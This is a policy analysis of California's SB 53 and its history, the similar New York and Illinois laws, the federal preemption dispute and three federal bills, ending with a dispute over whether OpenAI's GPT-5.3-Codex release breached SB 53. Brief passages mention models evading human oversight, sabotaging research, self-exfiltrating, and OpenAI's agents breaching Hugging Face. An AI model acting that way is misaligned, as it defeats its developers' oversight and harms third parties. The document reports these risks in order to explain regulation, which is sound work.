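California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU's duties began. The largest AI developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not limit how dangerous a model may be, and it does not let any state agency find a company's risk tiers inadequate, as the EU's AI Office can. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a much stricter bill a year earlier.

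### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and the bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers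 meant to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if the model wasn't used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted the next attempt to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he asked a group of researchers for advice.

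Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. It released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. Between the two, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The group wrote that evidence of CBRN risks from novices had grown since the draft, and that the companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps". Wiener's office quoted this passage in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. The group endorsed no particular bill. It made recommendations on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, and called its general approach "trust but verify".

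Wiener then reworked SB 53 to follow the recommendations. The version before the Assembly in the summer of 2025 protected contractors who reported risks and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, as the Assembly committee explained. It also would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold, according to a California Legislature analysis, and to undergo independent audits starting in 2030. Amendments in late August and early September removed the audits, the contractor protections and the attorney general's power to update the definition. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The final law requires a summary of assessment results instead of a specific disclosure that a model crossed a threshold. One change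 broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50.

The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition in the law itself |
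| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Updating who is covered | A state board, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Unredacted safety documents | Attorney general could request them | Developer must keep them for five years |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

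SB 53 kept three elements of SB 1047, the failed bill that preceded it. These were the idea of a written safety protocol, protections for some whistleblowers, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the failure of SB 1047 shaped the new bill, which the committee called "very light-touch".

### Who is covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's revoked order. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

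The computing total includes fine-tuning and other later training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A start-up that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. Trade groups wanted the bill to state that the original developer has no obligations for copies that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final text doesn't settle the question.

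The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a range of five to eight companies, including Microsoft.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, but his objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. His working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that passage in opposing the bill. The best defence of SB 53's scope is that the law requires so much less than SB 1047 that a badly placed threshold does less damage. The legislature also conceded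 in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
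| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about following the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What developers must publish and report

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The committee reads it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A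 company that seldom used outside assessors could therefore say so and still have a complete framework. The EU code, by contrast, normally requires outside evaluation.

SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. When Anthropic released Opus 4, by contrast, only its own policy required it to apply ASL-3. A developer can still change its framework, including by loosening a threshold, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the whole framework at least once a year.

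Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to include routine information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Companies that already published detailed cards have little more to do, but xAI can no longer release a frontier model without publishing any safety information, as it did with Grok 4.

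Because the law requires only summaries, outsiders may still be unable to check how a company scored its tests. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 gives the state no authority to review the redactions. The attorney general could presumably seek the unredacted copy in a lawsuit, which may be why developers must keep it for five years, but the state would first need grounds to sue. The trade groups had wanted developers to be free to omit sensitive material without justifying each redaction.

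Transparency reports cover only models that a developer deploys, meaning those it makes available to others for purposes other than development or evaluation. A company might use a powerful model internally for months before deploying it. Large developers must therefore send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. Only a developer's own framework can require it to carry out an assessment, so the developer decides how much testing to do.

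A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law's definition covers four kinds of event, most of which involve actual harm. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

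OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules, but it got only a small part of this. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Brookings says this provision covers standards such as the EU AI Act's, but the statute mentions only federal measures. The substitution also does not extend to the state's requirements for frameworks or transparency reports.

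### Penalties and who can sue

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement, and failing to follow its own framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller developers have reporting duties but face no fine under it for neglecting them.

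SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper group, with revenue just over $500 million. SB 1047's first-offence penalty could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53's penalty is for failing to publish, report or comply, not for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press's calculation that the maximum comes to $20,000 per life in an incident that kills 50 people is misleading. Wiener's office stated that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, but victims could still bring any claims that other laws allow.

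The trade groups thought the penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The legislature didn't add a correction period, though a court can set a small penalty for a small lapse. Alexandra Tsalidis, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the Public Press that even a low fine matters, because without one companies would have no reason to comply. The fine would still be a weak deterrent if violating its framework let a company release a valuable model months earlier. The publicity of a lawsuit might hurt such a company more than the fine.

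### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 responds to what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the "evidence dilemma". A state that regulates before it understands a risk may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. California chose to require the disclosure of evidence now and leave decisions about safety standards for later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, called this "evidence-generating policy".

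The law relies on developers to design their own tests and safeguards because they know most about their models. The working group cited tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, to show why trust alone was not enough. Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal facts the company would rather keep quiet, and the ban on misleading statements makes hiding them legally riskier.

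Anthropic, the only big developer to support the bill publicly, also argued that without a legal requirement, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 protects a careful company against rivals that publish nothing, but it offers less protection against those that publish a weak framework and follow it.

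Critics doubt that transparency is enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. Brookings asked whether transparency reports would contain meaningful information or become boilerplate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), however, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

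That defence is strongest for the "trust" half of the approach. If the legislature had written a test score into law in 2025, it would have chosen from benchmarks on which models were already outperforming experts. But independent checks can change as the technology does, so the need for flexible standards doesn't justify leaving them out. The legislature dropped the audits even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation. Two other Californian laws, signed in 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors that starts in 2029. According to Moses, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

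### The narrowed whistleblower protections

With no auditors, the state relies more on employees to learn whether a company follows its framework. SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. Contractors lost coverage, which matters especially in this industry because developers hire outside specialists to attack their models before release. The committee confirmed that neither these testers nor any outside auditors are covered.

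SB 53 protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects those who report any violation of its transparency rules, such as a missed report to Cal OES, if they have reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred, even if nobody was at risk. The San Francisco Public Press also wrote that the law requires serious harm or extreme risk before it protects employees, which overstates the requirement.

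Employees outside the safety teams also have some protection. California's general whistleblower law already bars retaliation against any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a superior. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law excludes contractors and does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 expressly preserves the general law and makes it more useful by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to breach its own framework. For example, an engineer on a product team who learns that such a developer has skipped a biological weapons test its framework promised can now report a suspected violation of state law. Before 2026, the company might have broken only its own policy. The engineer would still have no such protection for reporting a belief that the framework itself is dangerously weak.

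SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the whistleblowers it covers. If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, and courts can order temporary relief while a case continues. Large developers must give staff an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Luskin (2025) criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credited it for the secure channel and for requiring companies to post employees' rights in workplaces.

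Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the narrower definition. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and a spokesperson declined to answer further questions. When the San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records, it received only letters that organisations had sent to other committees. In these letters, opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. The trade groups argued, for example, that existing law already covered AI and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test. The letters do not show whose wording the legislature adopted.

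### How Cal OES has put the law into practice

Cal OES mainly responds to wildfires and other emergencies, but it also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the new reporting portal. Developers can use the portal to confidentially submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can use it to report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the portal, repeats the statute's wording on internal-use summaries and adds no guidance on how detailed they should be.

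The governor's 2026–27 budget included only two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The whole office was to have 1,914 positions. The California Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million. Because of late amendments, the estimates legislators saw while considering the bill did not include Cal OES's costs. Two people can probably receive and file the submissions, since five companies reporting every quarter would produce only 20 summaries a year. Judging whether a developer's assessment is technically sound is much harder, and SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to do it.

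*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices that remain after the first year: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The group is well informed but close to its subject. One writer, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at Cal OES.

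Officials cannot easily fix some of these problems by themselves. SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations to recognise federal reporting rules, but it gives no agency express power to specify what a framework must contain. Unless the legislature acts, the required level of detail will depend largely on which frameworks the attorney general challenges as non-compliant and what the courts decide. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself. The recommendations also include mandatory independent oversight and emergency shutdown powers similar in aim to parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

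By 1 January 2027, Cal OES must begin giving the legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must begin doing the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must advise by the same date whether the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue still identify the developers at the frontier.

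## Did other US states and Congress follow California?

Two states have followed California, but Congress has not. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose duties much like those in California's SB 53 on the same large companies. Both require faster incident reports than California does, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Congress spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over whether to override such laws. By December 2026, its members had put forward three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none is law.

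### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) called the RAISE Act, SB 53 and a Michigan bill the most significant proposals since the veto of SB 1047, and observed that such bills now focused more on transparency and less on liability.

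The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was still stricter than SB 53. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after securing amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

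Illinois then adopted the audits that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that technology companies lobbied hard against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
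| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
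| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The choice of supervisor may matter as much as the deadlines. New York's Department of Financial Services has experience checking internal controls at banks and insurers, and its new AI office will publish annual reports. California and Illinois rely on emergency agencies instead. In Illinois, the attorney general also receives the reports and is the only official who can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

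The Illinois audits address a weakness in SB 53, which obliges a large developer to follow its own framework but does not require an independent check. SB 315 requires an independent audit, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. If a framework promises a biological uplift trial before each major release, the auditor can establish whether the company ran the trial, but SB 315 does not ask the auditor to judge the quality of the trial or whether the company set its capability threshold too high. The audit requirement starts in 2028, more than two and a half years after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

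Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and says they form a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The first description seems closer for these three laws. A company can meet the strictest version of both the audit and incident-reporting duties by hiring an auditor for Illinois and reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. The patchwork description is more convincing as a prediction, because other states could write definitions that conflict with the existing ones.

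### The dispute over federal preemption

That prediction is the main argument for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The first serious attempt came before any of the three state laws existed. On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of such bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

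President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without going through Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Trump implicitly acknowledged this by also calling for legislation to set a single national framework. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

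The idea returned to Congress in a more serious form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 2025 moratorium had offered no federal rules in place of the state ones. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

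Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States kept their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules, but state legislatures could not have added to them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

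Three months later, in December, none of the three pending proposals would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. One of the three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan says the two are still talking, so preemption could still return in exchange for Republican votes.

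### One national rule or many state experiments

A developer trains a model once and offers it across the country, so a state that sets conditions for releasing the model is in practice setting them for people in other states, who never elected its legislators. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out another argument from supporters of a national rule, that consistent standards would cost companies less and favour innovation. States may also lack the staff and expertise to oversee these models. California budgeted for two positions at Cal OES to carry out SB 53, while Anthropic depends on a federal agency to assess nuclear risks that it cannot discuss in public, which no state could easily do.

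The states have legislated, but Congress has not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State laws have also given Congress a model. The July FRONTIER Act used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it included annual audits like those in Illinois. If a moratorium on state AI laws had passed in 2025, its drafters would have had no state frontier laws to build on.

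The sharpest objection to the July bill was about timing. The bill relied on a new market of private assessors, which Americans for Responsible Innovation expected to take years to set up, but its preemption clause would have applied immediately and had no expiry date. The country could have lost its existing rules well before the replacements worked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also criticized preemption in the June draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written.

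Bullock's assessment separates the question of whether to have a federal law from the question of whether to forbid stricter state laws, which people often confuse in political debate. National competence and consistency are good reasons to have a federal law, but much weaker reasons to forbid stricter state laws, at least until the federal law is running and does as much as the laws it replaces. A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep some of the inconsistency that companies dislike, but the burden looks small at present because there are only three state laws and they are closely matched. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for such a minimum, along with mandatory safety standards set by the government and independent evaluations.

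The legislators who wrote the state laws do not claim that state action is enough. On 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact, with outsiders verifying compliance. They said they still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

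### The three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. They differ on who evaluates the models and how much a developer must prove before release.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
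| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| What triggers government action | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | A planned deployment, inside or outside the company, or a serious and immediate danger |
| Could the government block a release? | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
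| Who evaluates the models | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| When measures begin | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Emergency powers almost at once, most others after 18 months |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan revised in November, would have given the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order sooner, on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary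 would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the daily maximum for breaching the bill's ordinary duties.

The secretary would learn of such a risk partly from the private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one, give it access to unredacted records and let it judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

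This goes further than an Illinois audit because the assessor judges the safeguards themselves. But the July version treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that forecast enormous medical or economic benefits could use them to defend a considerable chance of disaster. The assessment duty also applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, measured over three years, so a company that spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would have been exempt.

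**The MONITOR Act** would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime, under which the government could stop a release without first finding an emergency. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations to verify safety. Schiff had argued for independent monitors within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

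Under **the SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, presumably including a company in Hugging Face's position. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing frontier models, require meaningful human oversight and limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues read this as effectively allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

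People disagree about whether private or government evaluators would be more competent. Trahan's office argued in its *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same innovation as the companies they assess. But a private assessor would depend on those companies for its income, and the July FRONTIER Act ordered yearly reports on whether assessors remained independent of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar plan, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster as well as more independent. It also warns that a compulsory check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. The SAFE AI Act would depend heavily on that capacity.

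The proposals would also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability but has not shown that the model has it, as happened with Anthropic's Opus 4. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would probably struggle to justify a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could release the model. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release it without approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend on the standards the government wrote, which could include a "cannot rule out" test.

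Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but call its timetable its biggest problem. Most of its measures would begin eighteen months after it became law, which is about as long as the period between Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and the publication of the draft. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. If the SAFE AI Act became law on that Congress's first day, most of its measures would begin in July 2028.

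## Does crossing a threshold create a legal duty?

Crossing a capability threshold can create a legal duty only indirectly under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it. A developer promises in its framework to apply certain safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, and the law then requires it to keep that promise. The first dispute over such a promise came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Six months later, OpenAI reported a far more serious crossing and decided by itself what to pause.

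### What triggers a duty

The laws rely on facts that a regulator can establish without testing a model: how much computation the developer used, how much it earns, when it releases a model and whether something has gone wrong. Developers' thresholds instead depend on what a model can do, which developers judge largely from their own tests.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a declared crossing adds |
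|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Training with more than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Signatories of the code must act on their own risk tiers |
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | Training with more than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The developer must do what its framework promises at that threshold |
| SB 53's transparency reports | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Possibly a mention in the summary of risk assessments |
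| SB 53's incident reports | One of four kinds of event, most involving actual harm | Nothing |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| A developer's own framework | Tested ability, as the developer judges it | The promised safeguards |

These triggers can apply to a harmless model and not to a dangerous one. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model turns out to be of little help with biology. The company must still publish a framework and report on the model when releasing it. Suppose instead that a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 10^24 FLOP that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. SB 53 requires nothing of the start-up, and the EU's systemic-risk duties apply only if the Commission designates the model.

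For companies that SB 53 covers, crossing a threshold creates a legal duty through the company's own framework. If a large developer's framework promises a safeguard at a certain threshold, and the developer concludes that a model has reached it, releasing the model without that safeguard violates the statute, even if nobody in government has judged the model dangerous.

The EU code has a similar result but works more loosely, through risk tiers that each signatory defines. The AI Office can dispute whether the tiers and the company's decisions were adequate, whereas a California court would consider only whether the company had done what it promised.

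Under both systems, the duty begins when the company itself finds that it has crossed a threshold. Companies already had a reason to avoid making that finding, because safeguards are costly, and SB 53 adds the risk of a lawsuit.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to its system card, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

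This was another precautionary activation. OpenAI applied the High label because it could not rule out High capability. The model passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

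The dispute was over what the High label required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists safeguards for each threshold. For High cyber capability, they include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. This clause covers OpenAI's own use of the model, although the public release prompted the complaint.

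The neighbouring column describes the risks that the safeguards address. One of these risks arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project read the safeguards as compulsory for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read them as compulsory only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

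OpenAI had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", that it intended the narrower reading, and that it would make this explicit in future versions. It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework requires. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that acknowledgment is close to admitting a breach.

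In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The spokesperson also said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

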